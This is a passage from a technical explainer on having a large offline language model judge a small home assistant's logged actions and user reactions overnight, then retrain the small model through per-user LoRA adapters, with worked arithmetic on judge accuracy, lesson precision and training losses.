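# Using a large offline language model to train a small, continually retrained model for one user

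## How a large model can train a small one from a user's logs

An assistant that serves one person can run on two language models. The small one, the student, acts for the person and has to be fast and cheap to run. The large one, the teacher, never talks to the person. Hours later, it reads a log of what the student did and how the person responded, and labels each action good, bad or unclear. Those labels determine what goes into the training data for the student's next version. Most work on this arrangement dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it used simulated users.

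One evening, the user of a home voice assistant says "make it cosy", and the student dims the living-room lights and turns up the heating. The user says "no, just the lights", and the student turns the heating back down. This exchange doesn't change the student itself, so the next "make it cosy" will turn the heating up again unless something carries the correction over.

Some products already combine a fixed list of commands with a language model, but they don't learn from the user. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* describes open-source software that first checks requests against the list, because that is fast. The list handles plain commands such as "Turn on the kitchen light", and the language model is used only when the list fails, as with "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" "Make it cosy" is also an indirect request, and no list can determine what it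 means in a particular house.

### One day and one night

While the student works, ordinary software writes down each request, the action that followed, and the reaction, meaning whatever the user said or did right afterwards. Overnight the teacher adds its label. An invented entry for the example might look like this, with the last three rows coming from the teacher:

| Part of the entry | Content |
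|---|---|
| Situation | Tuesday 20:14, living room; lights at 100%, heating at 20 °C |
| Request | "make it cosy" |
| Action | lights to 30%, heating to 22 °C |
| Reaction | "no, just the lights", four seconds later |
| Verdict | bad |
| Reason | the user kept the dimmed lights and refused the heating |
| Corrected action | lights to 30%, heating unchanged |

The corrected action becomes a lesson, an example that the student will train on. Its input is the situation and the words "make it cosy", and its target output is "lights to 30%". The input leaves out the user's reaction because the student won't have it the next time it must choose. If the user had said "lovely", the lesson could have used the original action as its target. If the user had said nothing, the teacher would probably have given the verdict "unclear" and produced no lesson, though it is hard to decide how a teacher should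 interpret silence.

A training program then uses the day's lessons to adjust the user adapter, a small set of extra weights that belongs to one user. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output for a given input. The program usually mixes in older lessons so that the model keeps its earlier skills. By morning the assistant has loaded the new version, and on Wednesday evening "make it cosy" should dim the lights without changing the heating. One lesson may be too weak to produce this change, or it may have too strong an effect and make the student less likely to adjust the heating even when somebody asks for it.

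The closest example of this cycle in the research literature is a simulated shopping assistant. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) gave a very small model (0.6 billion weights) 30 shopping tasks a day, had a simulated user comment on each attempt, and used a judge to pick the attempts worth learning from. Training took one to four minutes a night on a single graphics card. Every morning, the model was tested on tasks that were never used in training. Some runs simulated a full year.

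Kongsilp tried several judges, and the one closest to a large teacher was a second small model trained to imitate a large model's labels. The large model, which had 32 billion weights, labelled tens of thousands of recorded user reactions once, in advance. This judge then did the nightly reading with its weights fixed. It was given the request and the reaction but not what the assistant had done. The teacher in the "cosy" example is given the whole entry, which should make its task easier, but Kongsilp's results don't measure that directly.

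Training can also run during the day. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that starts training during the user's set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse input, or when the user's calendar shows a meeting. The scheduler pauses training when the user comes back.

### What the training changes

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, so that its weights shift towards them. Ordinary fine-tuning touches every weight and leaves behind a complete new model, which is a lot to store for every user. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a lighter method, low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of matrices, big tables of numbers that multiply whatever passes through them. LoRA keeps each matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x produces

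Wx + BAx

and training alters only B and A. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a million numbers in all. With a rank of 8, the rank being the inner dimension that B and A share, the two thin matrices hold 16,000 numbers between them. B starts as all zeros, so a fresh adapter has no effect until training begins. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues shrank the file that each adaptation needs from 350 GB to 35 MB. For a home assistant this also means that the adapter from the night before is just another small file, and undoing a bad night is a matter of loading it again.

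LoRA saves less computation than storage. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* that each training step still runs through the entire frozen model, so LoRA removes only about a third of the arithmetic. They were still able to train adapters for single users on an iPhone 17 Pro. Training on a history of 405 product reviews used about half a battery charge, and each token (a word or piece of a word) took roughly 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules. At those rates, training on a night's 40 lessons of 500 tokens, three times each, would take ten minutes and about 4% of the battery. However, the app had to stay open with the screen on throughout training.

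Training a small model on a large model's output is called distillation. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the term and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. In the paper, a small network for reading handwritten digits made 146 errors when it was trained without help. When it was also trained to match the probabilities that a larger network assigned to each digit, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67. The nightly loop is distillation in a looser sense, because much of what the large model gives the small one is feedback on something the small one has already done.

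From here on, "offline" means that the teacher runs later, outside the live exchange with the user. Google's *FunctionGemma*, which announces a small model for operating phones and other devices, uses the word in its everyday sense of working without an internet connection. A teacher in a distant data centre that reads the log at two in the morning is offline only in the first sense.

### Why two models

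People expect a light to respond immediately when they speak to it. A small model running in the house can avoid the delay of sending the request to a data centre, and of the long deliberation that makes large models good, but it can still be slow. In *On-Device LLMs for Home Assistant*, Birkmose, Reece and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to turn household requests into device commands on hardware with no graphics processor, and each request took five to six seconds. Accuracy was around 80 to 86% on messy requests from real people and on kinds of request outside the training data.

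Small models also depend heavily on training for their particular job. Fine-tuning raised the score of FunctionGemma, a model with 270 million weights, from 58% to 85% on a test of phone commands. Google used a prepared dataset that contained no individual's history, so the result doesn't predict how well training on personal logs would work. It does show how much a tiny model can improve with the right examples, which the teacher's role is to supply.

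The teacher has all night to work, and it can also see what happened after the student acted. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats each new message from a user partly as a reaction to the assistant's previous action. The judging runs separately from the live service, so the system can use a stronger model as judge and take several votes on each action without making anyone wait. At 20:14 the student had to guess what "cosy" meant, but by two in the morning the teacher has the user's reply, "no, just the lights", and perhaps a record that nobody touched the thermostat for the rest of the evening. With this information, the teacher can work out what the user wanted much more easily than the student could.

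The argument from running cost is weaker than it first looks, at least for a house. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Batch jobs, which a customer submits together and collects later, are half price. If a user gives 40 commands a day, and each takes 1,000 input tokens (instructions included) and 300 tokens of reasoning and answer, a night's labelling at the batch rate costs $0.16 for 40,000 input tokens and $0.24 for 12,000 output tokens, or $0.40 in total. The table extends the same assumptions to 30 days and to Anthropic's cheaper models.

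| Who does what | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 labels every log entry overnight | $12.00 |
| Opus 5.5 labels every log entry overnight | $6.00 |
| Fable 5.2 answers every command live | $24.00 |
| Haiku 5.5 answers every command live | $0.30 |

Renting the cheapest hosted model costs less than training a student, but the comparison changes when the student acts constantly. A program that watches a screen and decides every ten seconds whether to offer help makes 5,760 decisions in a 16-hour day. Having Fable 5.2 make them live would cost about $115 a day at the same token counts. A small local model can make them for the price of electricity, while the teacher reads a few dozen of them.

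Privacy is a better reason to run the small model at home, but using a remote teacher can undo it. The log shows when people are in, when they sleep and what they say to the assistant. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) observe in *LOCAL* that sending such records to a remote trainer weakens the case for running the assistant locally. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, although some customers can arrange otherwise. Liu and colleagues keep the judging at home with a system that answers the user, judges past answers and trains adapters on one 24 GB graphics card, always putting the user's requests first. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 13.5 GB of that card, so a frontier-sized teacher would not fit. A family that wants the best available judge therefore has to send at least part of the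 log outside the house.

### Four arrangements that look similar

Most distillation doesn't use data from the person the small model will serve. One example, from Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), is DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a set of compact models that learned from the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. For the home assistant, a developer could put ten thousand household requests to a large model and fine-tune a small one on the answers. This would teach the small model a sensible general idea of "cosy", which might well include the heating. Thinking Machines, a company that sells model training, explains a technical drawback in *On-Policy Distillation*: the student practises in situations the teacher gets into, so it gets no practice at recovering from mistakes that only a small model makes. Lessons from a user's log start from situations the student actually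 met. When the lesson is the student's own successful action, the training is also on-policy, meaning that the student learns from its own output. A corrected action is a hybrid, because the situation comes from the student's log and the answer comes from the teacher.

In some systems, the acting model reviews its own behaviour instead of relying on a separate teacher. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that decides when to offer help unprompted. In idle periods, the same model reviews which offers the user accepted or rejected, and looks for moments when the user later got stuck and it should have offered help. In a week-long study with ten real users, its F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both unwanted offers and missed chances. So self-review can work, at least for a week and when the model has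 real user reactions to learn from. Kongsilp's self-judging models also improved for about a week, but then lost most of their gains.

The teacher's size may matter less than whether the teacher changes along with the student. Hugging Face notes that many teachers in 2026 were no bigger than their students and were useful because they had better information or narrower training. A separate teacher with fixed weights at least applies the same standard over time, whereas a model that acts as its own teacher changes that standard as it retrains each night.

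Developers also use one model's feedback to train another before release, on labels gathered in advance, and every user then gets the same weights. This works well for teaching manners or arithmetic, but it can't teach the model what "cosy" means to each user. If one user wants only the lights and a neighbour wants the heating, their corrections push the same weights in opposite directions. With a separate adapter for each user, a correction affects only the person who made it.

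The alternative to training that takes the least compute is to keep notes and leave the weights unchanged. The assistant writes "cosy means lights only" into a memory file and adds the relevant notes to the model's prompt with each request. The note works at once, and the user can read, edit or delete it. Xia and colleagues use both methods in one system. A language model turns failures into short written instructions that take effect immediately, and weight training follows days or more later, when enough material has built up. Geyko and colleagues add that fine-tuning can draw on a user's whole history, while looking up notes brings in only a few records at a time. They also report that earlier studies found the benefits of the two to be additive. For a correction as clear as "no, just the lights", a note is probably the better tool. Training has more to offer for habits that nobody would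 think to write down, such as how dim this user likes the room at seven in the evening and at eleven.

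## Judging whether a past action was right

Everything the student learns overnight depends on the teacher's verdicts. The argument for trusting them has four steps:

1. Judging an action is easier than choosing one.
2. The teacher is a more capable model than the student.
3. The teacher has hindsight, above all the user's reaction.
4. Training on the teacher's verdicts can therefore improve the student.

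Each step holds in some situations and fails in others, and a home assistant will meet both kinds.

### Judging and acting

When the standard is clear, the teacher can assess an action much more easily than the student can choose one from many possibilities. Similarly, someone who can't write a computer program can still run one and see whether it crashes. "Cosy" has no such standard, so if the teacher has no information about whether this user wants the heating up, assessing a response is no easier than choosing one.

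Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, tested language models as judges of customer-service agents. The customers were simulated, and a mostly automatic check of the final records showed whether each task had succeeded. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the whole conversation, including the customer's goal and the agent's commands to the booking system. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations, so its verdicts were informative. But when Opus 4.8 did the agents' job itself, it completed 82% of the tasks, which is close to the 80% success rate among the conversations it accepted. The two figures measure different things, but they give little support to the idea that judging was easier than doing the job.

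The information a judge had mattered more than its skill at the task. GPT-5.4 was the worst of the judges at doing the work itself, but it ranked the agents as accurately as any of them. Another judge was shown neither the goal nor the agent's commands, and rated only how the conversation would have felt to the customer. Given one successful and one failed conversation, it scored the successful one higher 49% of the time, about chance, compared with 73% for the judge with the full record.

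### Knowing the world and knowing the user

The teacher's greater ability helps most with questions that have the same answer for everybody. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared models with people at judging whether an answer was accurate, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The most human-like models scored between 0.78 and 0.82, and the human average was 0.80.

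Models can also judge personal preferences well if somebody writes them down. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests assistants that operate a phone, the judge received an explicit list of criteria for each user. It agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.89.

Agreement is lower when the question is only whether the user would be satisfied. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people and models chose which of two conversations a user would prefer. The models agreed with the people 59% of the time (kappa 0.34), and the people agreed with one another 47% of the time. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports kappas of 0.52 and 0.60 between an outside judge and two annotators who rated the work of computer-operating agents. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) reports higher figures, 0.74 to 0.85, for ratings that included satisfaction, but it uses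 a different agreement measure that can't be compared directly with kappa.

Most of these studies compare the model with outside observers, who also have to guess what the user wanted. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) asked the users themselves. Twenty-one researchers tried a tool that builds a profile from a person's chosen papers and then writes literature reports to suit that person. They were satisfied with 73% of its output. Four language models then tried to predict which outputs each person had disliked, using the same papers and context plus six worked examples. The test set had two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would have been right about two-thirds of the time, and none of the four models did significantly better than that.

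*Information Satisfaction* (2026) also supports this conclusion. Judges given a reader's profile agreed with that reader's opinion of summaries no better than chance. The judges, Prometheus-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about a frontier teacher. Balepur and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, because although a better model might infer more from the same papers, it can't find a preference that the papers don't reveal.

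A longer profile can also lead the teacher to treat irrelevant facts as relevant. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), human annotators marked about 20% of the facts about a user as relevant to a given request, while language-model judges marked 40 to 60%. If the profile includes the fact that the user gets cold easily, the teacher might judge that turning up the heating was thoughtful, even though the user had just refused it.

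The teacher can have far more information than the student about heating systems and people in general, yet still model this user less accurately than a few weeks of logs would allow. In the studies where judges did badly, they had to predict satisfaction without seeing any reaction. The nightly teacher gets most of its advantage from having the user's reaction.

### Alexa's use of hindsight

Amazon used hindsight to improve its Alexa voice assistant before large language models could read the logs. If Alexa misheard a request for the band Imagine Dragons as "play maj and dragons", it found nothing, and some users tried again more clearly. *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that learned from these second attempts. It took three months of logs from millions of customers and grouped requests that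 followed one another within 45 seconds. It counted a group as ending in failure if Alexa couldn't handle the last request or the user cut it off with "stop", and as ending in success otherwise.

The system treated each group as a path through a Markov chain, a model in which every state leads to the next with a fixed probability. Let Q be the table of probabilities of moving from one request to another. The chance of starting at request s, passing through request t and ending in success is then

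P(success | t) × N(s, t), where N = (I − Q)⁻¹

and the matrix N adds up paths of every length. In the paper's example, one misheard version of the album title "Despicable Me" is followed equally often by the same mishearing, a second mishearing, a third mishearing, or failure. Both of the other mishearings always lead to the correct title, which then plays. The chance of getting there is 0.5 / (1 − 0.25), or two-thirds, while the original mishearing never succeeds by itself. Alexa therefore learns to replace it with the correct title.

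In a live comparison of over two weeks, these replacements reduced the rate of defective interactions by more than 30%, as measured by a model that scored user dissatisfaction. Three months after release, replacements that clearly helped outnumbered those that clearly hurt by 11.8 to 1. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* describes a typical bad replacement, in which many people fail to get a song and settle for the same chart hit, so the system learns to play the hit instead. Ponnusamy and colleagues report that Alexa replaced "Carter Five" by Lil Wayne with "Carter Four".

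The same paper warns that a replacement can help most users but make things worse for those with minority preferences. Alexa could treat every interaction without a complaint as a success because the mistakes averaged out over millions of customers. An assistant that serves one person has too few interactions for that, and if that person has unusual tastes, an average over other customers would be wrong for them anyway.

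Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, turned the same signals into training labels for Alexa. They used dissatisfaction to identify interpretations that needed fixing, and successful rephrasings to teach a model how to fix them. Annotators checked 1,000 of the automatic corrections and found 399 better than the original interpretation and 77 worse, with most of the rest tied. Device control was the exception, with more corrections worse (14) than better (9) in a sample of 100. Park and colleagues suggest that longer interaction histories and personal information would make the corrections more precise, and that Alexa should ask the user when a request is truly ambiguous.

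A user's complaint also doesn't show which part of the system failed. In *Self-Healing Through Error Detection, Attribution, and Retraining*, MacLaughlin, Rumshisky and colleagues used one model to find conversations that had gone wrong. Filters and a second model then picked out the failures caused by the domain classifier, which decides whether a request concerns, say, books or shopping. The researchers retrained the classifier on those cases as examples of what not to choose. Performance rose in six of nine domains, and five of those gains were statistically significant. When they skipped attribution and trained on all detected failures, performance fell in seven of the nine.

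At a strict confidence threshold, about 85% of the errors that the second model attributed to the classifier were the classifier's, but it found only 16% of such errors. Alexa had enough traffic to discard most cases. A home assistant with 40 commands a day has much less data to discard, but its teacher must also determine whether the student caused an error. If "cosy" was misheard as "rosy", the student may have responded sensibly to the words it received.

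### When the user doesn't know either

Hindsight also fails when the user can't see the result. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people read 150 of the study's customer-service conversations and rate how satisfying each one was. Of the conversations rated satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so the ratings gave no information about success. Two language-model judges' ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.83 and 0.85, so a judge can agree closely with people and still be useless for choosing lessons.

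Kongsilp found a similar problem with relying on what customers say. On a related set of customer-service tasks, his small judge approved 34 of 292 conversations because of how the simulated customer had ended them, but 20 of those 34 had failed. The judge had read the customers correctly. They were sincerely thanking an agent whose mistakes they couldn't see.

A user at home can see at once whether the lights have dimmed. But if the student sets Saturday's alarm for Sunday, the user may say "thanks" on Friday night and not notice the mistake until the next morning. A teacher that reads the log two hours after the thanks will label the action good. It would judge better if it waited until the alarm was due, or if it compared the stored alarm with the request, which doesn't require anyone's opinion.

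### What the teacher needs to see

The log therefore needs more than the user's words. The table shows how the teacher could go wrong if one part were missing.

| Missing information | Possible mistake |
|---|---|
| Request | The heating goes up and nobody complains, so the teacher approves, although the user had asked only about the lights |
| Action | The user says "no, not that", and the teacher has to guess what "that" was |
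| State of the world | The log records "lights to 30%", and the teacher approves although the lamp was offline |
| Reaction | The teacher relies on what most people find cosy and approves the heating |
| User history | The teacher takes a curt "fine" as a complaint from someone who always talks that way |

Kongsilp's judge isn't given the assistant's action, so it can't detect a failure that the user missed. *PersonaCUABench* shows that it helps to know what the user wanted. Its simulated users rated the results against their full needs, and those ratings separated successes from failures better than the outside judge's did.

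Extra information can also produce lessons that the student can't use. MacLaughlin and colleagues found that some correctly identified errors were ambiguous as training examples. The models that found the errors had received the whole conversation, but the classifier had received only one sentence, which made its original choice reasonable. Suppose the user refuses the heating because a guest is asleep in the next room. If the student has no information about guests, the lesson "don't turn up the heating" will be wrong on most other evenings. The teacher should check whether the student could have determined the right action from the information it had at the time before proposing a lesson.

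### Forms of verdict

A yes/no verdict is the easiest to collect and check. The student can copy an action judged right, but a "no" doesn't tell it what to do instead. MacLaughlin and colleagues had this difficulty with their classifier, because they knew which category was wrong but not which one was right. The problem is worse for a room with dimmable lights and a thermostat, where rejecting one setting leaves hundreds of others to choose from.

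A score can show that an action was partly right. The student got the lights right and the heating wrong, so it might score 50 out of 100. The training program still needs a cut-off for which actions to copy, and judges use the scale differently. GPT-5.5 graded about 0.8 points lower than Opus 4.8 on Bodhwani and colleagues' seven-point scale, so changing the teacher would change which actions pass a fixed cut-off. It is better to score the lights and the heating separately, as *iPrefBench* does with its criteria.

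"Unclear" is useful because many reactions don't show whether the action was right, but language models tend to underuse it. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, people called 22% of the comparisons a tie, while the two models did so for 0.6% and 7.4%. Models also tend to approve too much. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge suggestions for improving websites and apps, and the model accepted 43% of those that people had rejected. Adding one sentence that encouraged conservative judgements raised its kappa with the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.72 among human experts.

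Taking votes from several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When Bodhwani and colleagues compared agents of nearly equal quality, their best judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs, and averaging four judges gave the same error rate. Letting the judge decline pairs that were too close to call cut the error rate to 15% on the remaining pairs.

A written correction gives the student the most to learn from. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents UNO, a system that extracts corrections from ordinary conversations. If a user complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, a language model turns the complaint into rules such as "use accessible, non-technical news style". It then rewrites the answer to follow the rules and stores the new and old versions as a better and a worse example. Conversations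 without any follow-up produce no rules or examples.

UNO also tests whether the model could have predicted the rules without seeing the feedback. If it could, the system trains on the correction directly. If the feedback is very different from what the model would have predicted, it might be valuable new knowledge or noise, and Wang, Su and colleagues argue that the model cannot reliably distinguish the two. UNO handles these cases more cautiously by training a separate critic that comments on draft answers. This is sensible for logs pooled from many users, but a single user's surprising feedback is often the part worth learning, since a general model can already predict what most people mean by "cosy".

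The teacher should propose a corrected action only when the user's reaction indicates what it should have been. "No, just the lights" almost completely specifies the corrected action. After "No, not like that", the teacher should label the action "bad" without proposing a correction, because it would have to invent one.

### A small model that reads reactions

Ordinary users give this kind of feedback without being asked, and models can often interpret it. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a language model to score user satisfaction in logged programming conversations, and manual reviewers agreed with it in over 87% of cases. The reviewers relied partly on thanks and complaints in the user's next message. Kongsilp also cites work on machine translation in which users' implicit signals were more useful than their star ratings. His own small judge, introduced in the previous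 section, is the most detailed published attempt at a model that interprets users' reactions for a nightly loop. He made three versions, each with 0.6 billion weights.

The first version used no large model. Kongsilp trained it mainly on about 40,000 reactions from a public dataset that already had satisfaction labels, and added silent and non-committal replies labelled "unclear". It could answer 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one part missed), 0 (wrong) or "unclear". There was no middle score, so it had to give a high or low score or abstain. It also abstained whenever its confidence was below 0.70. It still mistook politeness for satisfaction, scoring "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" at 100 with confidence above 0.9.

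For the second version, Kongsilp had Qwen3-32B label 110,906 reactions from six public datasets. Real conversations contain few hard cases, so he also had the large model write 4,728 reactions, including sarcastic, vague and politely unhappy ones. He kept its probabilities for all five answers so that the small model could learn where the large one was uncertain. He then set the confidence threshold at 0.65, the lowest value at which the small model answered yes to no more than 3% of the reactions the large model had labeled no. At that threshold, the small model gave a verdict on only 30% of test reactions and chose the same side as the large model on 92% of those. When he held one type of task out of training, the error rate on that type ranged from 0.5% to 8.1%, and was highest for booking and ordering.

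That 3% limit measures disagreement with Qwen3-32B, not errors about the user. If the large model mistakes a complaint for praise, a small model that copies the mistake still passes. Despite its size, the large model did make such mistakes. Under the guidelines for the third version, it classified as approval about half of the politely unhappy reactions it had written, about half of the sarcastic ones, and a quarter of those in which a user settles for something second-best. Some of those sentences may not have conveyed the intended reaction, but that probably doesn't explain error rates this high.

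In the third version, the model first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging, silence and moving on without comment all count as unclear. The model chooses a score only if it judges the reaction clear with a confidence of at least 0.80, and the score itself needs a confidence of at least 0.70. Qwen3-32B labelled 63,248 reactions this way and judged 41% of them unclear.

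Kongsilp then gave the last two versions the same 2,622 recorded reactions. The new version labelled 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 15.8%, but it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because he had built the new version after seeing the old one fail with the same simulated shopper, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to one of that shopper's polite give-ups. Nobody has yet tested the reader in a nightly loop with real users.

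### How many lessons are right

A judge's accuracy can give a misleading picture of the training data it will produce. Let p be the share of the student's actions that succeed, a the share of successes that the teacher accepts, and b the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. Out of all actions, a fraction ap become good lessons and a fraction b(1 − p) become bad ones. Lesson precision, the share of accepted lessons that were in truth successes, is therefore

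ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

If a student succeeds 20% of the time and its teacher has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, then out of 100 actions, 20 succeed and the teacher accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 8 of the 80 failures. Of these 26 lessons, 18 are good, so lesson precision is 0.69. The teacher judges 90% of the actions correctly, but 31% of its lessons still teach a failure.

The table keeps a at 0.9 and varies the other two numbers.

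| Student's success rate | Precision if b = 0.10 | Precision if b = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 88% |
| 50% | 90% | 97% |
| 80% | 97% | 99% |

The formula is easier to use as odds, where the odds that a lesson is good equal (a/b) × p/(1 − p). With a 20% success rate, reaching 90% precision requires a/b = 36, so a teacher that accepts 90% of successes can accept only 2.5% of failures. Abstaining raises precision when it reduces b by a larger factor than a. A cautious teacher with a = 0.5 and b = 0.01 would produce only about 11 lessons from the same 100 actions, but 93% of them would be good. So few lessons may not be enough. In Kongsilp's longest run with the third version, clean but scarce lessons didn't preserve the student's gains.

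The published judges have a/b ratios well below 36. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, 60% of all conversations succeeded, compared with 80% of those their main judge accepted, which implies that a/b was about 2.7. With a student that succeeds 20% of the time, the same ratio would give a lesson precision of only 40%. A weak student's failures may be easier to spot, so the actual precision could be higher.

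Kongsilp's customer-service results varied greatly by task. His reader approved 50% of successes and 6% of failures on shop orders, but 6% of successes and 30% of failures on airline bookings. At a 20% success rate, lesson precision (the share of approvals that were successes) would be 68% for shop orders and 5% for airline bookings.

A home assistant's actions are more often right to begin with. The fine-tuned household models in the previous section handled 80 to 86% of difficult requests correctly, and at that level even b = 0.10 gives about 97% precision. But this average includes many requests that the student already handles well. It has most to learn from the requests it usually gets wrong, such as "Make it cosy". For those, p is low, so the teacher's mistakes make up a larger share of the lessons.

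## Turning judgements into training

A verdict has no effect on the student until a training program uses it to change the weights. In any situation s, the student has some probability π(a | s) of taking each possible action a. Most training methods push the logarithm of that probability up or down by a weight w:

w × log π(a | s)

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an expression of this kind to compare methods. The methods differ mainly in where the situations come from, who picks the action, and how w is set. A positive w makes the action more likely next time, and a negative w makes it less likely.

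Suppose that on Tuesday evening the student had a probability of 0.6 of responding to "make it cosy" by dimming the lights and turning up the heating, 0.3 of only dimming the lights, and 0.1 of only turning up the heating. It did the first, and the user said "no, just the lights". The table shows how the teacher could turn that correction into training.

| Form of label | What the teacher supplies | Effect on the student |
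|---|---|---|
| Accepted actions only | Nothing, because the action failed | None |
| Good/bad mark | "Bad" | The whole action becomes less likely |
| Preference pair | "Lights only" beats "lights and heating" | The gap between the two shifts |
| Score | 50 out of 100 | Depends on what the student usually scores |
| Corrected action | "Lights to 30%" | That action becomes more likely |
| Token probabilities | A probability for every token the student wrote | The step where the heating came in becomes less likely |

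### Copying what worked

The simplest method discards every action that the teacher didn't accept and trains on the rest. This is supervised fine-tuning, and its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

L = −log π(a | s)

The log probability of an action several tokens long is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. If the student had dimmed only the lights and the user had said "lovely", the loss would have started at −log 0.3, or 1.20, and fallen to 0.11 once the probability reached 0.9. Kongsilp's shopping assistant learned from its accepted attempts this way.

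The student learns nothing on that Tuesday. This method trains it only after an evening when it happens to choose the right action and only dims the lights, which at a probability of 0.3 takes about three requests on average. If the right action had a probability of 0.001, the user would get about a thousand wrong responses first. Copying successes therefore works well when the student is already right fairly often, but badly on the requests where it most needs help.

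### Why "bad" is not an instruction

The teacher's "bad" can also enter training directly, with a negative w. One danger is that log π has no lower limit, so a program that simply minimises it can go on pushing indefinitely. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss that levels off instead. It compares the student with a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training, through the ratio r = log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)). The loss is

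λ_good × (1 − σ(β(r − z))) for a good action,

λ_bad × (1 − σ(β(z − r))) for a bad one.

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The two λs set how much good and bad examples count, β sets how quickly the loss levels off, and z is a baseline for how far the student has moved from the reference overall. Good and bad examples don't have to come in pairs, which suits a household log, where each request got only one response. On models with 1 to 30 billion weights, KTO matched or beat the leading method that needs pairs, and it could still match that method with up to 90% fewer good examples.

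But a mark still doesn't contain the right answer. Suppose training halves the probability of Tuesday's action, from 0.6 to 0.3, and the probabilities of the other two actions rise in proportion. Dimming only the lights, which is what the user wanted, rises from 0.3 to 0.53. Turning up only the heating rises from 0.1 to 0.18, although it is worse than the action the user rejected. The student switches to whichever alternative was already most likely, and if that is also wrong, the user gets a new mistake on Wednesday.

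Good marks on other evenings help resolve this, because they show which outputs should become more probable. The student would take much longer to learn what "cosy" means from a log containing only complaints about it.

### Pairs and scores

When the user's reply reveals the right action, the teacher can store it with the wrong one as a pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without first building a separate model to predict scores. With a⁺ for the better action and a⁻ for the worse one, the DPO loss is

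L = −log σ( β log[π(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s)] − β log[π(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s)] )

Each update makes the better action more likely and the worse one less likely, and it changes the student most where its ranking of the two is most wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall even when the better action becomes less likely. Suppose "lights only" starts at 0.3 and "lights and heating" at 0.6. If training swaps these probabilities, the difference is log 4. If they instead fall to 0.2 and 0.1, the difference is again log 4 and the loss is identical, although 70% of the probability is now on actions that nobody compared. A pair trains the model only on which of two actions is better, so a developer who wants the better one to become common in absolute terms should add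 the ordinary copying loss for it.

A score leads to reinforcement learning, in which the student tries things and training favours whatever scores well. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual objective as

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the reference copy's. In its simplest form, w is the score minus some baseline. The baseline matters, because without one a mediocre 50 out of 100 would count as encouragement. If the student usually scores 80, Tuesday's action gets a weight of −0.3, and that weight applies to the whole action. The student becomes less likely to turn up the heating and also less likely to dim the lights, which was right.

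GRPO, a popular algorithm of this type, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts to get a baseline. A household can't supply these repeated attempts, because the user asks for a cosy room only once and doesn't want to be shown several versions.

Training on the corrected action avoids most of these difficulties. The loss is the same as for an accepted action, −log π(a | s), but the target is "lights to 30%", an action the student never took. For a single command with a clear correction, a more elaborate label would probably add little.

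### Labelling the student's own situations

A student that only copies a teacher's demonstrations gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which matters more in longer tasks. Getting the house ready for a week away, for example, might take 20 actions. If the student turns off the wrong radiator at step 3, it has no examples of what to do next and may make more mistakes.

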